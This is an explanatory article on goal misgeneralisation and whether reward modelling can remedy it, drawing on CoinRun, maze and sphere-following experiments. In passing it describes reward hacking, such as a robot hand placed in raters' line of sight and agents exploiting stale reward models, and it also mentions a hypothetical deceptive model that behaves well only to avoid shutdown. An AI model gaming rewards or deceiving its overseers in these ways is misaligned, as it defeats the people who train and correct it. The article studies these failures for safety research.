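# Reward modelling as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation

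## What are goal misgeneralisation and reward modelling?

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Reward modelling is a training method for cases where designers cannot write down a formula for good behaviour. They collect people's judgements of behaviour, fit a network that predicts those judgements, and train the system on the network's scores. Both ideas come from reinforcement learning, where a system acts, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes its policy (the part that chooses actions) to get more reward. It is unclear whether reward modelling can prevent or repair goal misgeneralisation, because the failure can occur even when every reward in training was correct.

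The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles, and the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin always lay at the far right end, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still navigated the levels competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. On every training level, running right and going to the coin had earned the same reward, so the rewards didn't favour one goal over the other.

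Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent continued through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The training algorithm also used a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward lay ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. The two networks had therefore learned different proxy goals from the same correct rewards, and neither goal was the coin. This matters for reward modelling because a reward model is also a network that learns from examples which situations deserve a high score.

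Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated this result at the AI company DeepMind in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible. Any reward it still collected came from bumping into coins on its way to the end.

According to Langosco and colleagues, a system can fail like this only if two conditions hold. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, since otherwise the agent memorises sequences of actions and performs badly in new settings. A proxy goal must also correlate with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Neither condition is demanding. The goal the agent learns then depends mostly on which is easier for the network to learn, and proxies are often easier because they use simpler features or come up more often. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used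 up a key. Training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

More varied training helps reduce goal misgeneralisation. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the outcome, but designers can only do this if they know beforehand which features that appear together in training will appear separately in deployment.

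### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define the failure for reinforcement learning. An agent trained on a reward $R$ meets a changed environment and earns little reward there because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward" $R'$. To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through the environment. On one explanation an agent with some goal produced the path, and on the other a mere device did, meaning a fixed rule that maps each observation to an action. Write $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ for the probability of the path averaged over possible goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ for its probability averaged over possible devices. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when test reward is low and, on average over the policy's paths,

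$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

They tried this on artificial paths in a small grid. For paths that led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was at work. For paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point, it gave 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. In practice, researchers therefore judge by looking at behaviour.

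Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for any learning system, whether or not it contains an inner representation of a goal. They ask which tasks the system's behaviour in a new setting can be seen as performing well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if that behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one, even though the system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if a small amount of tuning would get it to do the task, compared with learning it from scratch.

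One example of goal misgeneralisation involves no reinforcement learning. Researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and in each example the computer asked for their values and then gave the answer. The model correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given one with none, such as $6 + 2$, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question first.

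The definitions differ mainly in whether the system must be able to pursue the intended goal. Suppose someone put CoinRun's coins on ledges that the agent had never learned to climb, and the agent ran to the right as before. It would meet the definition of Langosco and colleagues, because it would be acting in a goal-directed way but getting little reward. Shah and colleagues would count this as a failure of capability instead. Their definition is more useful for thinking about repair, because a system that meets it needs, by definition, only a little tuning to do the intended task, provided somebody notices the problem and knows what to tune the system towards.

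Later work has mostly kept the core of these definitions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites both papers in defining goal misgeneralisation as competent pursuit of unintended goals on inputs unlike those in training. It treats the failure as part of the larger problem of predicting from an agent's training what it will do in new environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) starts from the proxy goal and adds a theoretical result about which training objectives allow the failure. Training usually aims to maximise average reward over the training environments, but a policy close to that optimum can still have the wrong goal. The paper proves that this cannot happen under a different objective, which is to minimise the largest shortfall from the best achievable reward in any environment.

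### Incompetence and specification gaming

A second example from Shah and colleagues distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from two similar failures. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each incorrect one. During training, the agent often had a partner bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced this bot with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert too, and kept losing reward until its total was far below zero, even though it could observe its recent reward.

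In a separate test they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This incompetence did much less damage than misgeneralisation. An agent that stands still or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while one that skilfully followed the wrong order made a large loss. Nobody designed the partner-following case to go wrong, so it is better evidence than CoinRun that the problem can arise without being engineered. The evidence isn't perfectly clean, though, because training included a side task of predicting where the partner was. This may have made following easy to learn, even though training never rewarded it.

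The other neighbouring failure is specification gaming, also called reward hacking. Here the designers' reward is flawed, and the system scores well on it without doing what they intended, for instance by exploiting a bug in a simulator. Langosco and colleagues' test for telling the two failures apart is to score the behaviour with the training reward. A system that games its specification scores high, while one whose goal has misgeneralised scores low, as the agent behind the anti-expert did. The test assumes that the reward function is still right in the new situation, which needs separate evidence when the reward is learned.

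In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is correct but consistent with several goals. An agent may still learn the wrong goal even if some of its training distinguishes that goal from the intended one. In a grid game built by Shah and colleagues, apples earned reward, monsters reduced it, and shields earned nothing but protected against monsters. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around it and concentrated on shields. In episodes of 200 steps, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields in preference to apples, even though in training it had been rewarded for eating apples and never for collecting shields. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, behaved properly.

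AI safety researchers often distinguish between outer and inner alignment. Shah and colleagues explain the distinction using three objectives: the ideal objective that the designers have in mind, the design objective that they build into training, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is outer misalignment, which leads to specification gaming. A gap between the design and revealed objectives is inner misalignment, which includes goal misgeneralisation.

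### How reward modelling works

Many tasks have no obvious reward to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, and the robot may learn to maximise a simple approximation without scrambling the egg well. But people can recognise a well-scrambled egg. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) made learning rewards from feedback into a general programme for alignment. A reward model learns from the user's feedback what to achieve, and a policy learns how to achieve it through ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's rewards. When the feedback comes from people, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

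Christiano and colleagues began by showing contractors pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each clip one to two seconds long, and asking which was better. The contractors could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. They took three to five seconds on average to judge each pair, and the agent needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment.

Next, the designers fit the reward model to the comparisons. It has to turn "this clip is better than that one" into a number for each clip, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. Let $\hat r(\sigma)$ be the reward model's total score for clip $\sigma$, summed over its steps. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

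$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat r(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat r(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat r(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat r(\sigma^2) - \hat r(\sigma^1)}}.$$

Suppose the two clips' scores are 2 and 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, and the predicted preference for the first clip is $7.39 / 10.11$, or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same figure, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Chess ratings work on the same principle, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict each player's chance of winning.

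Training adjusts the network so that its predictions match the choices people made. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \left[m_i \log p_i + (1-m_i)\log(1-p_i)\right],$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip in pair $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the person chose that clip, 0 if they chose the other and ½ for a tie. If the person did prefer the clip with score 2, the pair contributes $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. If the person preferred the other, it contributes $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training pushes harder to close or reverse the gap. Christiano and colleagues made a further allowance for human error and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This brings the 73% down to about 71% and caps every prediction at 95%, so that one careless answer cannot drag the scores very far.

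Finally, the policy trains on the reward model's scores as it would on any other reward. Christiano and colleagues ran these processes at the same time: the policy produced new behaviour, people compared clips of it, and the reward model trained on their answers. The reward model learns to predict people's choices between pairs of clips, but its scores are then used to train a policy. This mismatch can lead to policies that are worse than the best available, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

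Language models go through the same steps, with written answers in place of clips. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 hired contractors wrote example answers, which the researchers used to train an initial policy. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to a larger set of prompts. The researchers trained the reward model on rankings for some 33,000 prompts, then used it to train the policy further on 31,000 prompts without human labels, where the reward model's score was the only judgement of each answer. Most of the ranked answers came from the initial policy, not from the policy later trained with the reward model.

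### Three links that can break

In reward modelling, therefore, people express their intentions through feedback, which is used to train a reward model, which is then used to train a policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) groups the method's failures in much the same way, into problems with the human feedback, the reward model and the policy.

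Human feedback can fail to convey what the designers want. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images and could not tell whether the hand was at the object or in front of it, so the robot learned to place its hand in their line of sight. Comparisons can also lose information when the raters are sincere. In an example from the same paper, a rater always sees that action A is worth 1, while action B looks worth 10 on 40% of occasions and 0 on the rest, when the rater overlooks its value. B averages 4 and is clearly the better choice, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them would score A about 0.4 higher. Feedback also depends on whose preferences are collected. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their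 labellers and themselves.

Even with faultless feedback, the link from feedback to reward model can fail, because many reward functions may explain the same choices. Shah and colleagues work through a small case. Alice dislikes stopovers strongly, dislikes night flights, and prefers to pay less. Her assistant learns a weight for each feature from two past bookings. On both occasions she took a night flight that happened to be the only one without a stop:

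| Option | Cost | Stops | Night flight | Score with Alice's true weights (−1, −5, −3) | Score with the learned weights (1, −5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First booking: chosen | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| First booking: rejected | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| First booking: rejected | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Second booking: chosen | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second booking: rejected | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
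| Second booking: rejected | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's choice first each time. But the learned set gives higher scores to expensive flights and night flights, so when several non-stop flights are available, the assistant books the worst of them. As in CoinRun, the training data were correct but fit two interpretations, though here the error is in the reward model rather than the policy. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation because their definition applies to the assistant as a whole. When judging reward modelling as a remedy, it is better to distinguish this case as a misgeneralised reward model, because the part that failed is the one meant to supply the right goal.

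The link from reward model to policy can break even when the reward model is right. Leike and colleagues call this the reward-result gap, which is the difference between the reward model and the reward the agent seems to be optimising, judging from its behaviour. The gap has many causes, such as too little exploration or stalled training, and a good number of them just make the agent incompetent. In goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense, the policy stays competent but pursues a different goal. The two links leading to the reward model make up the outer alignment problem, and the link from reward model to policy is the inner alignment problem.

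A more accurate reward model does not close that last gap by itself. CoinRun's reward was exact, and the agent still ran past the coin. Casper and colleagues class this failure as fundamental, meaning that a method that fully overcame it would no longer be a form of RLHF. Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example in a system trained on human comparisons. Programmers compare pairs of proposed code changes, a reward model learns from their choices, and a policy trained on its scores becomes very good at writing changes that people accept. The intended goal is code that does what the programmers asked for, but the policy's goal is to get people to click the "merge" button. As long as useful code is the best way to get the click, the reward model gives the same score to a policy pursuing either goal.

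## How could a learned reward help when goals go wrong even under correct rewards?

A reward model can at best reproduce the reward the designers would have written if they had known how. In CoinRun they did know how, so it seems a perfect reward model would have produced the same agent. Reward modelling therefore seems to solve a problem other than goal misgeneralisation.

That objection holds for the levels on which the agent trained. But a reward function gives a value to every possible situation, and a policy learns only from the situations it meets. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines exactly when such experience is useless for telling two goals apart. Write $R$ for the intended goal, $\tilde R$ for the proxy goal, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average in level $\theta$ under goal $R$. A level is non-distinguishing if

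$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

which means that every policy that is best for the proxy goal there is also best for the intended goal. However accurate the reward, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly on such a level loses nothing by it.

A few training levels that distinguish the goals may not be enough. Suppose total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels distinguish the goals. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible average reward, so training that ends within 0.01 of the optimum may produce that policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen, but in CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels helped a great deal.

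The CoinRun agent, then, lacked reward from situations in which the coin was not at the wall. The programmers could supply it by moving the coin, because the game detects when the agent touches one. A reward model is worth considering when designers can find or create situations that separate the intended goal from an unintended one, but have no programmed reward for them.

### What to achieve and how to achieve it

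Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the reward model should learn the goals while the policy learns how to achieve them. This division depends on two assumptions.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" assumes, among other things, that a model can learn users' intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". The paper argues that this is plausible because most people learn what others want, and because machine learning has handled other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when given enough labelled examples. It acknowledges that current methods perform poorly outside the training distribution, but doesn't treat this as contradicting the assumption. The assumption is crucial for goal misgeneralisation because the reward model has to be accurate in those unfamiliar situations.

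The other assumption is that, for many tasks, people can judge an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. For example, a computer can take a very long time to find a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, but it can check a proposed trip quickly. Reviewing a research paper is likewise easier than writing one. Yes-or-no questions are an exception unless the user also wants an explanation, because judging a bare yes or no takes as much knowledge as giving it. For outcomes that people cannot judge unaided, the proposal adds recursive reward modelling, in which already trained agents help with the evaluation.

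Leike and colleagues also give a short argument that a suitable reward exists. If any courses of behaviour avoid the failures designers worry about, a reward given only while the agent's behaviour stays among them will make every optimal policy acceptable. The argument is sound but covers only optimal policies. They add that, in practice, the reward model must be able to represent this reward, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly, and the trained agent must come close enough to the rewarded behaviour. The CoinRun agent failed to meet the last condition.

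Goal misgeneralisation under a correct reward is an instance of the reward-result gap, so Leike and colleagues acknowledged from the start that an agent with a correctly aligned reward may still behave wrongly. Measuring the gap requires inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the agent's behaviour. On CoinRun's training levels, this would not reveal the gap until the coin was moved, because every successful path fits both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level.

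The paper discusses ten approaches to the difficulties of reward modelling and lists three of them as ways to narrow the reward-result gap: adversarial training, uncertainty estimates and better inductive bias (a network's built-in tendency to generalise one way rather than another). It also suggests that designers may have to make the reward model compensate for the agent's weaknesses, for instance by steering the agent away from unsafe states, as well as capture what people want. This weakens the division of labour somewhat, because a reward that compensates for one policy's faults is no longer a plain statement of the goal and may suit the next policy badly.

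The division still helps locate the fault when something goes wrong. The policy is at fault if the reward model gives the bad behaviour a low score, and the reward model is at fault if it gives a high one. Leike and colleagues also tentatively suggest that learned rewards might generalise more easily than learned behaviour, which would make the reward model the better place to store a goal. CoinRun's critic is a reason not to rely on this, although a critic predicts future reward, whereas a reward model scores behaviour directly.

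### A perfect reward model in CoinRun

An attempt at a CoinRun level can end in four ways. The table gives the true reward for each and the reward the agent would receive if the goal were to reach the right-hand wall.

| | Right wall reached | Right wall not reached |
|---|---|---|
| **Coin reached** | True reward 10, wall reward 10. Every success in training | True reward 10, wall reward 0. Never occurs in training |
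| **Coin not reached** | True reward 0, wall reward 10. Never occurs in training | True reward 0, wall reward 0. Every failure in training |

In training, the coin lies against the wall, and touching the coin ends the level. The agent therefore reaches both the coin and the wall, or it dies or runs out of time before reaching either. The two rewards agree in these two cells, on the diagonal of the table, and differ in the other two.

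If a perfect reward model replaced the game's reward, it would correctly give 0 to an agent that reached the wall without the coin. But no training level produces that outcome, so the policy would receive the same rewards as before, make the same updates and still learn to run to the right.

A reward model that learns from human comparisons may also settle on the wall if people compare clips only from the training levels. The coin reward and the wall reward predict the same choice for every such pair, so no number of comparisons will favour one over the other. A single comparison can help distinguish them if one clip shows the agent taking a coin in mid-level and the other shows it reaching the wall without a coin. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the probability that a rater prefers the first clip is about 95% under the coin reward and about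 5% under the wall reward. One choice of the coin clip therefore favours the coin reward by 19 to 1, and two independent choices favour it by 361 to 1.

So the reward model must score the off-diagonal cells correctly, and the policy must then train on them or have its choices checked against those scores. The amount of off-diagonal training a policy needs is hard to predict. In their CoinRun replication, Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a maze where a mouse agent had to find cheese. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance improved, but the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

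### Training on where no programmed reward exists

A reward model could help by scoring situations for which nobody has written a reward, so the policy can keep training after conditions change. For instance, the egg-scrambling robot could keep practising in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Leike and colleagues note that when distribution shift spoils a policy, fine-tuning can sometimes recover it if the reward model is still intact. However, they regard distribution shift as a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy, perhaps because a sound reward model can correct the policy, but correcting the reward model takes new feedback. Both networks may also have learned from the same narrow range of situations. If coins always lay next to walls when people gave their judgements, the reward model may have picked up the same false association as the policy, and further training would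 then only strengthen it.

The policy also has to do the right thing occasionally, or the reward model will have nothing to reinforce. CoinRun makes this easy. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran a script there that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right, and it collected the coin in 55.5% of levels with randomly placed coins. An agent that ignores coins will therefore still collect enough of them to learn from. In a larger environment, an agent that is competent at the wrong task may almost never do the right one by accident.

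An agent that continues training also continues to make mistakes, and some mistakes are too harmful to make even once. Leike and colleagues mention a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients and an assistant that sends an email it shouldn't have. This approach therefore suits simulators and tasks where people can undo the damage. Training also can't run indefinitely on old feedback, because agents in Atari games learned to exploit reward models that had stopped receiving new feedback.

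### Labelling cases that separate the goals

Designers could instead look for situations in which the intended goal and a likely proxy would lead to different actions, and ask people which outcome they want. The 19-to-1 calculation shows that a few well-chosen labels can achieve what thousands of ordinary ones cannot.

Sometimes only a person can say which goal was intended. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not determine whether the agent should pursue colour or shape, so its choice is a failure only if the designers meant it to pursue lines.

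The hard part is thinking of cases that distinguish the intended goal from other goals. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange the meeting where Alice would like it" gave the same results throughout its training. One example in which Alice preferred a video call because of an epidemic would have separated them, but few designers would have thought to include it. The paper lists other conditions that hold throughout the training data, such as cheap clean water and the absence of a major world war. A deceptive model, which behaves well because it expects to be shut down otherwise, would add another difficulty.

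People can judge a situation before it occurs. Leike and colleagues suggest using a generative model of the environment to create hypothetical events for people to label. They expect this to be difficult because the model would have to depict states the agent has never visited, and the resulting videos might omit important details or make no sense to the viewer. Describing the situations in words may be more practical.

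The minimax-regret method automates part of the search by training the policy against an adversary that picks the levels on which the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. If the policy ignores the coin, the adversary gains by moving the coin away from the wall, so designers don't need to know beforehand which proxy the policy has learned. However, the method assumes that the reward is reliable on the levels the adversary finds, and the paper acknowledges that reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. Reward modelling could help only if the learned reward is correct on those levels. If the reward model rewarded reaching the wall instead of the coin, a policy that always reached the wall would show no shortfall on any level, and the adversary would have no reason to move the coin.

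Armstrong and colleagues searched for competing rewards instead of difficult levels. Their agent learned from rewarded and unrewarded situations in ordinary CoinRun levels, then collected images from 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it received no reward. An algorithm used both datasets to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by looking at one typical high-scoring image for each. After further training on the coin reward in the new levels, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for a standard agent. The experiment supports the idea that one human judgement at the right point can redirect a policy. However, the evidence is limited because a company was testing its own proprietary algorithm on a single game, where two candidates happened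 to be enough.

### Choosing among plans at run time

A reward model can also influence behaviour without retraining the policy. The system generates several answers or plans, the reward model scores them, and the system uses the highest-scoring one. If people correct the reward model, the system's choices change at once.

This works only if the list of candidates contains a good one. A policy that has learned to run right may produce a hundred plans that all end at the wall. A planner that searches through possible actions has more options, but the reward model must then be accurate about actions the agent has never taken. Leike and colleagues see this as a way to avoid disasters, because the agent could discover an unacceptable outcome while planning and avoid causing it. This also requires the agent's predictions to be accurate.

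*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes PlaNet, a planning agent from 2018 with three learned models. One estimates the current state, a transition model predicts how actions will change that state, and a reward model scores the predicted states. At each step, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the reward model's scores along the way, and uses the totals to refine its plan.

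If such an agent has a poor transition model, it misjudges the results of its actions and behaves incompetently. If its reward model is biased, it may plan well for the wrong outcome. Ngo and colleagues point out that improving the transition model will probably reduce incompetence, but could increase goal misgeneralisation when the reward model is systematically biased, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

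Suppose a planner in CoinRun has a reward model that gives reward for reaching the wall at the end of the level. While its transition model is poor, the planner misjudges jumps and often dies before getting there. With a better transition model, it clears the obstacles and reaches the wall nearly every time, but collects the coin only when the coin is in its path. It has improved by an ordinary measure of skill. This does no harm in a game, but the anti-expert experiment showed how much harm competence at the wrong task can do.

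Ngo and colleagues argue this rather than show it experimentally, and their argument depends on the bias being systematic. Still, it points to a drawback of planning with a reward model. In an agent like PlaNet, the reward model serves as the agent's goal, so there is less room for a separate policy to learn a different one. But if the reward model has misgeneralised, the agent will pursue the wrong goal more effectively as its planning improves. The advantage is that designers know which component to inspect. A single network may also learn to plan internally, with goals stored somewhere in its weights, though Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far existing networks do this.

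### Asking a person when the reward is uncertain

A system could learn several rewards that fit the training data and consult a person when their scores differ. In CoinRun, a coin reward and a wall reward would give the same scores throughout training but different scores once a coin appeared mid-level. Shah and colleagues suggest this kind of deferral as a general remedy for goal misgeneralisation, but they note that the threshold for consulting a person is hard to set. A system that acts only when all its rewards agree may ask too often to be useful, while one that averages them depends heavily on the initial probability assigned to each.

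The method fails silently if every reward model contains the same mistake. If five reward models all give reward for reaching the wall, they will still agree when the coin moves, and the system will not ask any questions. The method works only if at least one model has learned something close to the intended goal and the system asks before acting on the others.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested a related approach in CoinRun, in which an agent gets help when it is uncertain. They trained one agent with the coin always at the far right and a second, as a stand-in for a human expert, with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent's choice of action looked unusually uncertain, the second chose for it. All five measures of uncertainty they tried improved on the first agent's unaided performance across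 1,000 levels.

However, the agent timed its requests poorly. It usually asked for help after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin there, and rarely when it came across the coin mid-level. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than all five measures, probably because it brought in the expert earlier. The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, a network trained to flag observations unlike those in training. It did better than the five measures but only about as well as asking at random.

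To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two further networks directly on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. The network given the raw image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network given only the first agent's internal representation of the image called the expert less often with the coin present (6.1%) than with it absent (13.4%), and tended to call near ledges, where many of the coins lay. This suggests that the agent's representation didn't include the coin. The agent had no need to represent it, because it had always been able to succeed by running right.

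A reward model may do better, since people's judgements could teach it about features that the policy ignores. Trinh and colleagues did not test one, so their results are only indirect evidence on this. But training a reward model only on levels where the coin lies at the wall would not require it to represent the coin separately, any more than training the policy did. Asking for help also leaves the policy's goal unchanged unless the answers are used to train it further.

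## Have learned rewards reduced goal misgeneralisation in experiments?

The most direct test of reward modelling as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation is *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024). It used the maze game in which a mouse learns to run to a corner instead of to the cheese. GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model from OpenAI, compared pairs of the mouse's runs, and the researchers fitted a reward model to its choices. They used the reward model's scores for the last third of the mouse's training. In most versions of the task, the mouse then earned more reward in test mazes. The result is encouraging, but the experiment was small, and its design makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the reward model.

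### GPT-4 as the judge in a maze

In the training mazes, the cheese was placed at random within a region in the upper right corner. The researchers varied the size of this region from 1, where the cheese never moved, to 10. In the test mazes, the cheese could be anywhere. The only reward was 10 for reaching the cheese. One agent trained on this reward for 75 million steps. The researchers paused another agent's training after 50 million steps to bring in GPT-4.

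The researchers gave GPT-4 samples from 300 of the agent's runs as text, with each maze as a grid of numbers in which 10 marked the cheese, and a list of the squares the mouse had visited. They told GPT-4 that training seemed to be working and asked in what settings the mouse might fail to reach the cheese. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. One such answer lists eight possible weaknesses, including larger mazes, moving walls and decoy cheeses. The researchers acted only on the one about location. They already knew that location was the proxy because they had designed the task that way, so the experiment doesn't show that a designer without this knowledge would have picked the right item from the list.

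Next they built mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and collected 158 runs of the agent in them, without training it there. They stopped each run at 50 steps, and the agent had reached the cheese in 46% of them. They then paired runs from mazes of the same dimensions, which gave 1,800 comparisons. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the runs in opposite orders, because it tended to favour whichever run came second (56% of choices, against 43% for the first). If the two judgements conflicted, they counted the pair as a tie.

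The reward model was a small image network that scored each step the mouse took. The researchers trained it with the same cross-entropy loss that Christiano and colleagues had used for human comparisons. The agent then trained on its original mazes for the remaining 25 million steps, using the reward model's scores instead of the game's reward. Only the reward model, not the policy, trained on the mazes with cheese in unfamiliar places.

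The researchers held back 16 of the 158 mazes and tested the reward model on 388 pairs that each included at least one run from those mazes. When the model scored one run clearly higher, GPT-4's label agreed in 95% to 97% of cases (precision). But the model recovered only 52% to 53% of GPT-4's clear preferences (recall), because it scored many pairs as ties. Only 39% of those ties were also ties in GPT-4's labels. The researchers consider the model's tendency to score pairs as ties useful, since it may filter out some of the noise in the labels.

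These percentages measure agreement with GPT-4, which was often wrong. In a separate test of 100 routes, half of which reached the cheese, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a route succeeded 77% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. When asked to solve 50 mazes, it solved only 10%, and those it solved all needed three moves or fewer. This supports the assumption behind reward modelling that judging a solution is easier than producing one, though GPT-4 was not a very good judge. A newer language model would probably do better.

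### What the maze results show

The agent with the learned reward did better in the test mazes than the agent trained only on the game's reward for region sizes 2 to 7 and 9. At the other sizes, including 1, the two did about equally well. The agent with the learned reward still earned the maximum reward of 10 in the training mazes, so this reward hadn't made it worse at solving them.

With a region of size 1, the cheese and the corner are the same place in every training maze, so even a perfect reward model cannot reward one over the other. The gain was largest at size 4, where the cheese's position varied enough to reveal when the mouse was ignoring it. In the largest regions, ordinary training had already taught the mouse to look for the cheese in more places, so the reward model had less to correct.

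Nait El Barj and Sautory also tried mixing the two rewards,

$$R' = \lambda \hat R + (1-\lambda) R,$$

where $\hat R$ is the learned reward and $R$ the game's. The results above use $\lambda = 1$, which drops the game's reward altogether. With an equal mix ($\lambda = 0.5$), the agent did no better than the ordinary one when the region was smaller than 4. The paper's explanation is that the reward model penalised biased behaviour only rarely and mildly, and the game's reward swamped these penalties.

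In the text, the researchers don't state how many random seeds they used or how much the results varied between training runs. This is a serious gap, because two agents with identical settings can behave differently in tests like these. Gains at seven sizes and no reported losses make pure luck less likely, but the size of the true effect remains unclear. No replication or larger test seems to have appeared since.

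The paper calls its test "zero-shot", meaning that the agent doesn't train on the test mazes. This is true of the policy, but the reward model had learned from mazes made the same way as the test mazes, with the cheese placed anywhere. The experiment therefore shows what a reward model might do when people have already included the right kind of new situation in its training, but not what it would do in situations unfamiliar to it.

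### Why a noisier reward might help

The game's reward was already exact on the training mazes, and the learned reward was at best an imperfect copy of it. The mazes were also the same as before, so it is odd that switching to the learned reward improved the mouse's goal.

Nait El Barj and Sautory suggest that the reward model had learned to penalise a mouse for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The game's own reward penalises this only weakly. If the region is small, a mouse that heads for the corner will usually find the cheese nearby and still collect the reward of 10. It loses only through discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. The experiment used a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so a ten-step detour reduces the value of the cheese by about 1% ($0.999^{10} \approx 0.99$). A reward model that scores every step could penalise the detour much more heavily.

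If this is right, the learned reward helped by giving more frequent feedback, even though it contained no better information about the goal. Programmers could have got the same benefit by writing a reward function that gave the mouse a small reward for each step towards the cheese. Alternatively, any change of reward at that stage might have unsettled the mouse's habits and made it explore. The results are consistent with both explanations.

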